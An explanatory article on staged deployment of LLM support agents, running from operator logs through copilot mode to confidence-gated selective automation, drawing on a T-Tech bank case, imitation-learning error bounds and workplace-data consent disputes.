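# Staged deployment of LLM agents, from operator logs to confidence-gated automation

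## What staged deployment is and the terms it needs

Staged deployment brings an LLM agent into production by expanding, step by step, what it may do without human approval. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions in other software (a click, a form entry, a message to a customer) and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. For routine office work, the method has three stages. In logging, software records workers doing the job, and engineers train a model on the recordings. In copilot mode, the agent proposes actions and the workers accept or override them. In selective automation, the agent acts alone when an action passes a confidence check, and a human handles the rest.

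### One support case at three stages

In an invented example, a customer of a bank that also sells mobile service asks in the support chat to get back a phone number she used to have. An operator, the human worker whose job the agent will learn, picks up the chat. He opens the bank's procedure for available numbers and asks whether she wants the number on the eSIM already in her phone (a software SIM with no card) or on a separate SIM. She answers that she wants it on the eSIM, in place of her second number. He types the old number into a form, clicks "Next" and then "Replace number", tells her the change is done and closes the chat.

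Four of these seven actions are critical actions, meaning they have effects outside the interface. The question and the confirmation reach the customer, clicking "Replace number" changes her phone service, and closing the chat ends the conversation. The other three only move the operator through the bank's own screens. Now suppose three customers make the same request, one at each stage.

| Action | Critical? | Logging | Copilot mode | Selective automation |
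|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the procedure | No | Operator | Agent | Agent |
| 2. Ask: eSIM or separate SIM? | Yes | Operator | Agent proposes, operator overrides | Agent (score 0.95) |
| 3. Type in the old number | No | Operator | Agent | Agent |
| 4. Click "Next" | No | Operator | Agent | Agent |
| 5. Click "Replace number" | Yes | Operator | Agent proposes, operator accepts | Operator (score 0.71) |
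| 6. Confirm the change to the customer | Yes | Operator | Agent proposes, operator accepts | Agent (score 0.93) |
| 7. Close the chat | Yes | Operator | Agent proposes, operator accepts | Agent proposes, operator reviews |

During logging there is no agent yet. Each time the operator acts, the software stores what was on the screen and in the chat at that moment, along with the action. The time-ordered record of one case is called a trace.

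In copilot mode, the agent performs the three harmless actions itself and stops for approval at each critical one. At the second action, it wrongly proposes a message about delivering a new SIM card, because most customers in the traces who asked for an old number wanted one. The operator rejects the message and writes the question himself. His override leaves a record of the situation, the rejected proposal and the action he preferred. An acceptance leaves a record of only the proposal and its approval.

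Selective automation needs a second model, the critic, which engineers train on those accept and override decisions. The critic takes a situation and a proposed action and returns a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of whether the action is correct. A rule, the gate, executes the action if the score reaches a threshold τ and otherwise hands control to a human. With τ at 0.90, the agent sends the question and the confirmation without approval. The click on "Replace number" scores 0.71, below the threshold, perhaps because this customer has three numbers and wrote "the other one". An operator works out which number she means and clicks, and the agent continues from the new screen. The operator also reviews the closing of the chat, because closing a case wrongly hides every earlier mistake in it.

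Coverage is the share of work that the gate lets the agent handle alone, and it depends heavily on the unit counted. In the last column of the table, the agent alone handled five of seven actions, two of four critical actions, and no complete case.

Each stage produces data that the next one needs. Engineers use the traces to train the model that makes proposals in copilot mode. They then train the critic on operators' decisions to accept or override those proposals, and use the operators' corrections to train the first model further. To set the threshold, engineers pick a starting value using copilot decisions that they kept out of the critic's training, then adjust it during a trial period in which the agent runs the actions that pass the gate but a human reviews each case before it closes.

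### The T-Tech system

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in detail. The team works at T-Tech, and its agent serves a bank's support chat. They posted a preprint in April 2026, and the paper appeared that July in the industry track of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Operators at the bank work in a business process management (BPM) platform, which puts the chat, the customer's records and step-by-step procedures for standard requests into one interface. The proposing model and the critic both start from Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. The team chose that size because larger models exceeded its limits on response time and GPU memory. The eSIM case above follows the outline of a sample dialogue in the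 paper, but the overrides and scores are invented.

The paper is inconsistent about human approval in the last stage. In its description of the method, critical actions that pass the critic run end to end, and only the closing step may stay with a human. In the ethical statement, Borovkov and colleagues write that sending messages and making irreversible account changes require explicit human approval. The table follows the method description. Under the ethical statement, an operator would also have approved the question and the confirmation.

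### States, actions and policies

The more formal terms come from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of someone doing it.

A **state** is everything the agent receives when it has to choose an action. When the eSIM case reaches its fifth action, the state holds the chat so far, the customer's profile with her two numbers, the form with the old number in it, and the four earlier actions. For LLM agents in general, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the state at step $t$ as the whole observable history,

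$$s_t = (x, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the initial task, the $a$'s are past actions and the $o$'s are what the software returned after each. It follows that a mistaken message at step 2 remains part of every later state, even after an operator has put the screen right. T-Tech's version of the state is narrower: the last 30 chat messages, the relevant parts of the screen, and the actions taken in the session. It can also hold less than the operator knows. A customer may attach a photograph, which a text-only model cannot read, or the operator may have heard about an outage that no screen mentions.

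An **action** is one step by the agent or the operator. T-Tech's agent has nine commands, which let it send text to the chat, open a procedure, click a control, fill in a field, choose an option from three kinds of selector, close the chat or transfer it to another operator. The type of command does not determine whether an action is critical. Borovkov and colleagues give messages and the end of a conversation as examples of critical actions, but the critical suggestions they track in production also include clicks. Including clicks seems right, since "Next" and "Replace number" are both clicks but only "Replace number" changes a customer's phone service.

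The **horizon**, written $T$, is the number of actions a task takes, so a trace is a sequence $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T$. In the eSIM case, $T$ is 7. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports longer tasks for agents that repair software, of up to 80 turns. The horizon matters because the damage from imitation errors can grow faster than $T$.

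A **policy** is the trained model that maps a state to a next action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The **expert** is the source of correct actions. At the bank, this is the operator. In the experiments of Li and colleagues and of Lauffer and colleagues, it is a stronger language model whose behaviour a weaker one copies. Researchers can query a model for the right action in any state, as often as their budget allows, whereas an operator gives one answer while a real customer waits.

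**Behaviour cloning** is supervised training of a policy to predict the expert's action in recorded expert states. Formally, engineers look for the parameters that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s), a)\big],$$

the average penalty $\ell$ for disagreeing with the expert, over pairs of state and action from the traces. The formula measures agreement with the operator and has no term for whether the customer got her number. It also counts the recorded action as the only right one, although a second operator might have looked through the customer's products first and arrived at the same result.

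### From steering a van to answering a chat

Behaviour cloning is about three decades older than language-model agents. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van along a path through the Carnegie Mellon campus. Lauffer and colleagues and Borovkov and colleagues cite the paper for behaviour cloning, although the network learned from 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction, rather than from a person's driving. Pomerleau hoped to train on images from a human's drive, but he foresaw that a network trained only on good driving would never learn how to get back to the middle of the road.

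Pomerleau took up both the plan and the difficulty in a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network learned from a person at the wheel, with the camera image as input and the driver's steering as the target. A competent driver keeps to the centre, so the recordings contained almost no examples of recovery. To create some, Pomerleau's software shifted each camera image sideways to produce 14 more, as if the van were too far left or right, and corrected the steering direction for each. This works because the geometry of a road determines the right steering for a shifted view. In a support chat, if the agent has just promised a customer a SIM card she did not ask for, no formula gives the best next message, so somebody has to supply it.

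Ross and Bagnell (2010) described the general form of the problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. An agent breaks that assumption because its actions determine which states it meets next. One mistake leads to a state that the expert's recordings do not cover, where another mistake is more likely. The difference between the states in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts is called **covariate shift**. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's actions for states that the learner itself reached and retrains on them. They tested it on video games, where a learner can drive off the track repeatedly without doing harm.

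Language models entered this line of work when they began to operate software. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The model could not use the browser's commands without training, so the OpenAI team collected about 6,000 human demonstrations and first trained it to predict the commands people had issued. The bank's logging stage works similarly, except that its records come from operators doing their ordinary jobs rather than from people giving demonstrations to produce training data. More recently, Lauffer and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, adapted DAgger to agents that fix bugs in code.

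Those agents practise in isolated copies of a codebase, where a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. The bank cannot let a half-trained agent talk to customers to see which states it reaches. In copilot mode, the agent's proposals show what it would have done, but an operator must approve them before they reach the customer. Borovkov and colleagues call their procedure "DAgger-like", and it differs from the original DAgger largely in this approval step.

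### Two meanings of staged rollout

In the eSIM case, staging means expanding the agent's permissions over time. Software companies also use "staged rollout" to mean releasing a product to more and more users, perhaps one per cent of customers, then ten per cent, then everyone, though the product can have its full powers from the first day. A bank could give every customer copilot mode at once, since an operator would have to approve each critical action, or it could give one per cent of customers an agent that acts entirely alone. Restricting permissions limits which mistakes can reach customers, rather than how many customers a mistake can reach, and the required approvals produce corrections from which the agent learns.

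Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that permissions are a separate choice, because developers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. In their view, a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action still has low autonomy. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Their "operator" is a user who directs all the work, which differs from the word's meaning in a support centre.) *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's much older ten-level scale for remote control of undersea vehicles.

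T-Tech's copilot mode does not fit any single level of Feng and colleagues' scale. They place the copilot idea at the bottom, where an agent may suggest an action but waits for approval before executing it. The bank's critical actions work this way, but ordinary ones run without approval. That is closer to the approver level, where the agent turns to the user only in specified risky situations. Permission depends on both the action and the type of case. The engineers divide traffic into **slices**, groups of similar cases such as one customer issue, and train a separate policy and critic for each. Requests for old phone numbers could run in selective automation while a rarer kind of request stays in copilot mode.

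The two kinds of staging can also run at the same time. To compare workflows in controlled experiments, T-Tech randomly assigned some customers to human operators only and others to selective automation. For customers in the second group, the gate determined what the agent could do in their cases.

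## Training a first policy on operator logs

Before a model can propose anything to an operator, engineers have to turn ordinary support work into training examples. Borovkov and colleagues describe this conversion in enough detail to trace a single action from the operator's screen to the training data. The policy they trained on these examples matches the operator's exact action about two times in three. The prompted models they tried all matched far less often, though they were given little information in the comparison.

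### From screen to training example

The BPM platform records whole sessions. At each step it stores an HTML snapshot of what the operator could see, including back-office information that the customer never sees. The log also includes the chat, the operator's clicks, form edits and procedure openings, and metadata such as time stamps and case routing. T-Tech typically records for a week, or at least one business cycle, to capture the normal pattern of work.

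Raw HTML is a poor input for a language model because much of it describes layout, and a redesign can change it even when the operator's task stays the same. T-Tech's engineers therefore wrote parsers by hand to extract the elements relevant to a case and put them into JSON, a text format made of named fields. This is feasible because the platform, unlike the open web, has a limited number of known screens. The resulting state contains the recent chat, the operator's earlier actions, the customer's profile, the active procedure and global notices such as incident announcements.

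Borovkov and colleagues write that a new process reaches selective automation within two weeks "without manual rule authoring". They avoid scripting conversations and clicks, but someone still has to write the rules for reading each screen and repair them when the interface changes.

Actions must be specified just as exactly. Each recorded interface action includes its target's `control_id`, the unique identifier of a button or field, so software can execute a predicted click without working out which "Next" button the model meant.

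Before training, detectors search the data for personal information. Some are fixed rules, such as patterns that match phone numbers, and others are trained models that recognise names in running text. Software then replaces each item with a neutral placeholder, using different letters for items of the same type within a session. Attachments, contracts and images are too risky to mask, so T-Tech deletes those fields.

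After these steps, the third action of the eSIM case might look like this (the field names are invented and the format is simplified):

```json
{
  "state": {
    "screen": "Available numbers: enter phone",
    "customer": {"name": "NAME_A", "numbers": ["PHONE_A", "PHONE_B"]},
    "customer_wrote": ["Can I get PHONE_C back? I used to have it.",
                       "On my eSIM, instead of PHONE_B."],
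    "fields": {"inp_phone": ""},
    "buttons": {"btn_next": "Next", "btn_back": "Back"},
    "past_actions": ["open_procedure", "send_text_to_chat"]
  },
  "action": {"name": "fill_input", "control_id": "inp_phone", "text": "PHONE_C"}
}
```

The letters matter because a model trained with one placeholder for all three phone numbers could learn to type a phone number but not which one.

T-Tech joins the steps of a session into one long text in which chat messages, screen snapshots and actions follow each other in time order. The engineers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing language model on examples of the desired output. The model receives the whole text as input, but the training penalty covers only the operator's actions:

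$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j}\log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j}\mid s_t, a_{t,<j}),$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token (a word or word fragment) of action $t$. This is behaviour cloning with the negative log-probability as the penalty $\ell$. In the example above, the penalty falls only on the last field. The screen snapshots inform the prediction, but training never rewards the model for guessing what the next screen will contain.

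Training took two passes through the data on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. T-Tech also tried an extra round of pretraining on anonymised operator demonstrations and on questions and answers generated from the bank's knowledge base. Borovkov and colleagues report that the extra round raised action accuracy by 5%.

### How often the policy matches an operator

Tool accuracy is the share of test states in which the model picks the recorded command. Action accuracy also requires matching arguments, such as the button or the text in a field. Most commands need an exact match. For chat messages, T-Tech used a looser comparison based on Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, so a small rewording still counts as correct.

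The fine-tuned policy reached 79.15% tool accuracy and 65.48% action accuracy. The same seven-billion-parameter model reached only 34.95% and 10.27% when prompted without fine-tuning. Gemini 3 Pro did best among the prompted models, at 47.78% and 32.93%. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B all had tool accuracies between 42% and 45% and action accuracies between 26% and 28%. Size alone evidently helped little, since Qwen3-235B-A22B has more than thirty times as many parameters as T-Tech's model.

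T-Tech also varied how much training data it used and how it sampled them. One version kept the natural mix of actions, another drew equally from each screen, and another drew equally from each command. The table gives argument accuracy on held-out examples, in per cent.

| Training examples | Natural mix | Equal by screen | Equal by command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 55.92 | 55.80 | 50.97 |
| 8,000 | 61.47 | 62.58 | 57.47 |
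| 16,000 | 67.15 | 66.82 | 62.02 |
| 32,000 | 69.60 | 69.22 | 67.47 |
| 64,000 | 71.19 | 70.77 | 69.28 |

With the natural mix, going from 4,000 to 16,000 examples added about 11 points, and going from 16,000 to 64,000 added only 4. In a separate experiment, a policy trained on 170,000 logged examples scored 71.25% on logged actions. The test sets may differ, but the results suggest that more recordings of the same kind would help little.

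Sampling equally by command lowered accuracy at every size. Probability theory gives a likely reason. Let $p(a\mid s)$ be how often operators choose command $a$ in state $s$, and $p(a)$ how often they choose it overall. Training on equal numbers of each command pushes the policy towards

$$p_{\text{bal}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p(a)},$$

which inflates rare commands. Suppose that in some state operators send a message 80% of the time and close the chat 20% of the time, while messages make up 50% of all actions and closings 5%. The ratios are then 1.6 and 4, so the balanced policy would close the chat with a probability of about 71%. Average accuracy could still conceal a benefit for rare commands, and Borovkov and colleagues give no breakdown by command for this experiment.

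### How much the comparison proves

Like behaviour cloning, the test counts only the recorded action as correct, even where another would have worked as well. Operators later rejected many acceptable copilot suggestions, which points to the same problem. Borovkov and colleagues don't report how often two operators choose the same action in the same state, which would help in interpreting the test score. A policy that scores 65% is close to the ceiling if operators agree 70% of the time, but well below it if they agree 95% of the time.

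The test cases may also favour the fine-tuned policy. They came from copilot sessions and fully automated sessions, and T-Tech's own policy had already influenced what happened in both. Borovkov and colleagues do not explain how they labelled these sessions. If they treated the executed action as the correct answer, the policy was marked correct for matching an earlier version of itself.

The prompted models were at a serious disadvantage. They received the session context and about a page of general rules, such as opening a procedure before writing to the customer. They had no worked examples (hence "zero-shot"), no manual of the bank's procedures and no agent scaffold, which is software that lets a model look things up, plan and retry. Borovkov and colleagues left out agentic systems because writing the full business process into prompts would have taken far more engineering than training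 on logs. That is a fair reason for a company to choose fine-tuning, but the accuracy of a prompted agent with examples, a manual and a scaffold remains unknown. The models also date from late 2025 and are no longer the strongest available.

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on travel booking, Zoom support and insurance claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the complete procedure as a flowchart in its prompt, while small Qwen models were fine-tuned on synthetic conversations that followed the same flowchart. Each system was tested on 200 simulated scenarios per domain. The prompted model scored higher on 14 of 15 quality measures. For insurance claims, a procedure with 55 steps, it averaged 4.78 out of 5 for task success, against 4.47 for a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters. But the fine-tuned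 models cost between 128 and 462 times less per conversation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the training conversations, played the customers and judged the results, though a second judge, GPT-4.1, also rated the prompted model higher. A larger limitation for the bank's case is that these agents only held conversations, without operating software or learning from real staff.

For *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) built simulated hospital-record, insurer and fax systems and wrote 135 administrative tasks, such as appealing against a denied claim. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on example runs for 100 tasks and tested it on the other 35. It completed 14 (40.0%), compared with 9 (25.7%) for a prompted Claude Opus 4.6 and 6 (17.1%) for Qwen 3.5 before fine-tuning. The five-task lead over Opus could be chance, because its 95% confidence interval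 runs from −2.9 to 31.4 percentage points. The lead on individual subtasks, 83.3% to 75.0%, was statistically significant.

The example runs came from an agent that followed step-by-step instructions, so this isn't a test on workplace traces either. Written guidance also made a large difference to the prompted model. With general advice on navigating the systems and a structured text version of each page, Opus 4.6 completed 51.9% of all 135 tasks. Opus probably didn't get that advice in the fine-tuning comparison, although Bedi and colleagues contradict themselves about this.

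T-Tech's result therefore supports fine-tuning for a company that needs a small, fast model and already has the logs. It does not show that a frontier model with the bank's procedures in its prompt would do worse. The logs may still contain operators' habits that no manual describes, but testing that would require giving both models the manual.

### What the recordings leave out

A policy trained on operator logs cannot learn from information the logs omit. The bank's logs lack customers' photographs, news that never appears on screen, and operators' phone calls, and T-Tech's logging software misses some forms and forwarded messages. Such gaps, together with actions the agent cannot perform, accounted for an estimated 6.9% of the copilot suggestions that operators rejected. Deleting attachments to protect privacy also removes the evidence on which operators acted.

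The operators' traces also show what they clicked but not why. When the expert is a language model, its traces can include reasons. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), web agents write out their reasoning, a plan and notes to themselves before each action, and a student model can learn from all of it.

Missing causes are especially harmful when the log contains something else that predicts the operator's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings that show the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, since the two nearly always coincide. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. Including the dashboard in the state therefore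 makes the policy worse. Held-out recordings would not expose the fault, because the light predicts braking in them too.

T-Tech's 30-message window could contain a similar cue. In the recordings, the window moves when the operator scrolls. An operator who scrolls back to an old phone number is probably about to type it in, so the window's position predicts the typing, much as the light predicts the braking. The agent's nine commands do not include scrolling, so if nobody scrolls during a live case, the agent loses both the cue and the old message.

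*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses a related error, in which a model imitates an expert who knows more than it does and then treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose customers write to a bank that a transfer has failed. In 30% of cases the cause is an outage, which operators know about from a phone call, so they tell the customer to wait and close the chat. In the other 70% the customer has reached a spending limit, and the operator opens the procedure for limits. The screen and the chat look the same in both situations.

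A policy that reproduces these frequencies will announce an outage to 30% of customers, chosen without any knowledge of whether there is one. For 70% of them there is none, so 21% of all customers (0.3 × 0.7) receive a false message. The next action compounds the error. The message now belongs to the state, and in the recordings it appeared only during real outages:

$$P(\text{outage}\mid \text{operator sent the message}) = 1,$$
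$$P(\text{outage}\mid \text{agent sent the message}) = 0.3.$$

The policy has learned only from the first situation, so it closes the chat as an operator would during a real outage, even though its message was a guess.

Always choosing the most likely action would stop the false announcements, but the agent would never mention a real outage, and 30% of customers would go through the wrong procedure. A larger log would only make the 30% estimate more precise. Posting the outage on the operators' screen would help, since T-Tech's state includes global announcements. If the cause must stay hidden, operators' corrections after the agent's own messages can at least teach the policy that those messages are weak evidence.

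### Consent and the privacy of traces

A trace records both a customer and an operator. Borovkov and colleagues claim in an appendix that their safeguards keep all of customers' personal information out of training. Their ethical statement makes the weaker and more believable claim that T-Tech masks direct identifiers "when possible". They do not report how often the detectors miss personal information, and a customer's account of an unusual problem may identify her without her name. They describe operator onboarding and positive feedback, but do not say whether operators agreed to the use of their recordings for training.

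Meta faced a public dispute over consent in 2026. In April, it announced software that would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on its US employees' computers, to train agents in ordinary computer use. The software covered a specified list of applications and websites, and Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews, according to International Business Times Australia's *Meta Installs Software to Track US Employees' Mouse Movements and Keystrokes*. Employees could not opt out. They had agreed to monitoring of their work devices when they joined, according to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training*, but many objected to its use for training agents.

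*Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) reported that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme because they feared it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month, an engineer discovered that the collected data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company, and Meta switched the programme off within hours. Meta has said that participation would be optional if recording resumed.

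It is unclear how valuable the recordings were. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* says that a Meta manager denied on record in July that the company had trained its latest models on them, while Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, reportedly told staff that month that the data had been more useful than expected. T-Tech records only one work platform, which should capture far less of an employee's private life, but recording less does not mean that employees have consented.

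US employers generally need only tell staff about such monitoring, whereas European rules are stricter, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. Complaints against Scale AI may clarify some of the European limits. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers who produce AI training data. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November, according to Popular AI's *The people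 training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). The complaints concern surveillance, and there is no public evidence that Scale AI trains agents on the tracking data.

Employers can also sell records that staff created long before anyone proposed training an agent on them. International Business Times UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports that Google offered $10 million for internal data from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026 and left about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. In October, more than 120 US lawmakers urged the two companies to protect former employees' privacy. Google replied that it was not seeking personal information and that an independent third party would exclude or de-identify it. Those steps would not settle whether consent to workplace data collection extends to a later sale, which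 Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, called an "ethically gray area".

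## Why small errors grow over a long task

T-Tech's first policy matches the operator's action about two times in three, but a customer needs the whole case handled. The simplest way to get from one figure to the other is to multiply. If an agent chooses each action correctly with probability $p$, and a task takes $T$ actions that must all be correct, the agent completes the task with probability

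$$P(\text{success}) = p^T.$$

An agent with 99% per-step accuracy would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. With 95% per-step accuracy, it would complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that an agent can complete at a required success rate $s$:

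$$T_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance at about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a test of single actions therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability. If the agent must succeed 80% of the time, 99% accuracy is enough for only about 22 steps.

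The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so a single error fails the task. Software often allows repairs, though. An agent that opens the wrong procedure can click "Back", and its real success rate is then higher than $p^T$. The formula also treats all failures alike, whether an agent slips at the last step or goes wrong at the start and then sends six more misleading messages. How much damage a failure does depends on how the agent behaves after its first mistake, which is where covariate shift matters.

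### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell worked out how large the damage can be. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost that a policy $\pi$ incurs on average. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate on expert states, meaning the share of the expert's states in which the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$. The result, in the form Ross and colleagues give it, is

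$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

A short argument shows where the square comes from, for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. Imagine the learner and the expert handling identical copies of one case. Until they first disagree, they have taken the same actions and are in the same state, one that the expert's recordings cover. The probability that their first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the disagreement, the training data guarantee nothing about the learner, so the argument assumes the worst: a cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every step that remains. Adding up the possibilities gives

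$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon,$$

because $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities to leave the expert's path, and the other counts the steps that a departure can spoil.

For $T = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 25, or half of all the steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the total would be $T\varepsilon = 0.5$. A 1% average error rate can ruin half the work because the errors can be very unevenly distributed. Suppose the learner makes the wrong first move in half of all cases and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Its average error rate over 50 steps is 1%, but half the cases go wrong from the start, for an average of $0.5 \times 50 = 25$ ruined steps per case. Ross and colleagues cite an example that reaches the bound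 exactly, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions.

Errors spread evenly over the task do less harm, but the harm still far exceeds linear growth. The table gives the expected extra cost for an average error rate of 1%.

| Pattern of mistakes | T = 10 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each mistake costs only its own step | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No recovery, 1% risk at every step | 0.5 | 10.9 | 37.2 |
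| No recovery, all the risk at the first step | 1 | 25 | 100 |

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* attributes the quadratic growth to a learner that cannot get back on track. The eSIM case shows why an agent might not recover. Suppose the agent, acting alone, sends its mistaken message about delivering a new SIM card, and the customer writes back, "What delivery?" Operators who asked the right question rarely received that reply, so the traces contain few examples of how to answer it. But in many of the recorded chats, a message about delivery led to a request for an address, so the agent may well ask for the customer's address.

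The worst case assumes that no recovery is possible. If an expert could undo any mistake by losing only a small, fixed number of steps, training on the learner's own states, as DAgger does, can make the extra loss grow in proportion to $T$ instead. A task also cannot lose more than its $T$ steps, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as $\min\{T, \varepsilon T^2\}$. Once the error rate exceeds $1/T$, which is 2% for a 50-step task, the bound allows every step to be lost.

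### When length need not matter

Ross and Bagnell start from a given error rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from $n$, the number of complete expert traces, and ask how good a policy they can produce. Their answer removes the dependence on length under certain conditions. With $J$ now standing for total reward, so that higher is better, their guarantee for a deterministic expert is

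$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the largest total reward a task can bring, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies among which training can choose. The horizon does not appear. If the logarithm were 100 and success brought a reward of 1, then 8,000 traces would limit the loss to 0.1 for tasks of ten steps or of fifty.

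The proof avoids the second factor of $T$ by counting whole cases rather than single actions. A case in which the learner departs from the expert at any step loses at most $R$. To show that few cases contain a departure, Foster and colleagues use log loss, the negative log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's actions. Summed over a case, it measures how well the policy predicts the entire sequence of actions. They prove that when the policy is trained to minimise this loss, the share of cases with any departure falls at a rate of about $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the cases are.

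This is compatible with the quadratic bound. If a share $q$ of cases each contain one disagreement, the error rate per action is $\varepsilon = q/T$, and $T^2\varepsilon$ becomes $Tq$. The guarantee limits $q$ regardless of task length, so the error rate per action in this example falls as tasks get longer, whereas Ross and Bagnell hold it fixed.

The conditions decide whether any of this applies to an agent trained on operator logs.

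| Condition for the guarantee | Does it hold for T-Tech's policy? |
|---|---|
| Training minimises log loss | Yes, fine-tuning uses it |
| The expert's policy is one that the model could represent | Probably not, since operators know things the logs omit |
| The total reward has a limit R that does not grow with T | Yes if only the outcome of a case counts, no if every message can do separate harm |
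| The complexity of the policy class, log\|Π\|, does not grow with T | Partly: one model handles every step, but longer procedures may be harder to represent |
| The expert is deterministic | No, operators differ, so a weaker guarantee applies |

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because no policy can reproduce choices that operators base on information outside its state, such as an outage they heard about by phone. Foster and colleagues note that if even the best available policy disagrees with the expert at a rate $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step, the loss of ordinary behaviour cloning, trained to minimise the number of disagreements, can include a term proportional to $RT\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$. This term brings back the dependence on the horizon $T$, and more traces of the same kind do not remove it.

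T-Tech's learning curve flattened at about 71%, which is consistent with a problem of this sort, but also with operators varying in how they handle the same state. When experts vary in this way, the guarantee weakens to a loss that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many traces. The guarantee still doesn't depend on the horizon if the total reward is fixed. If every step carries its own reward, the number of traces needed can grow with $T^2$ even when one model handles all steps.

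Experiments by Foster and colleagues show how the condition on complexity can fail. They trained imitators to control a simulated walking figure and to play the Atari game Beamrider, and in both tasks the performance gap between imitator and expert stayed flat or shrank slightly as episodes got longer. An extra thousand steps of walking requires the same skill as the first thousand. In a third task, closing nested brackets in the correct order, the gap grew with length because longer strings need a more complex policy. Office procedures seem closer to the bracket task, since a 55-step insurance claim contains decisions that a ten-step one does not.

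Foster and colleagues also prove that, when the conditions hold, no method of querying the expert during training can improve the guarantee for every class of policies that shares parameters across steps. They still expect querying to help on some problems. For a bank whose logs probably violate at least one condition, the theorem is therefore a weak reason to stop at behaviour cloning.

### Steering and clicking

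A robot's errors can grow faster than quadratically. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study actions that are real numbers, such as a steering angle or a motor force. They prove that an imitator's error when deployed can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. This can happen even when the system damps out disturbances by itself and the expert's behaviour is smooth and deterministic.

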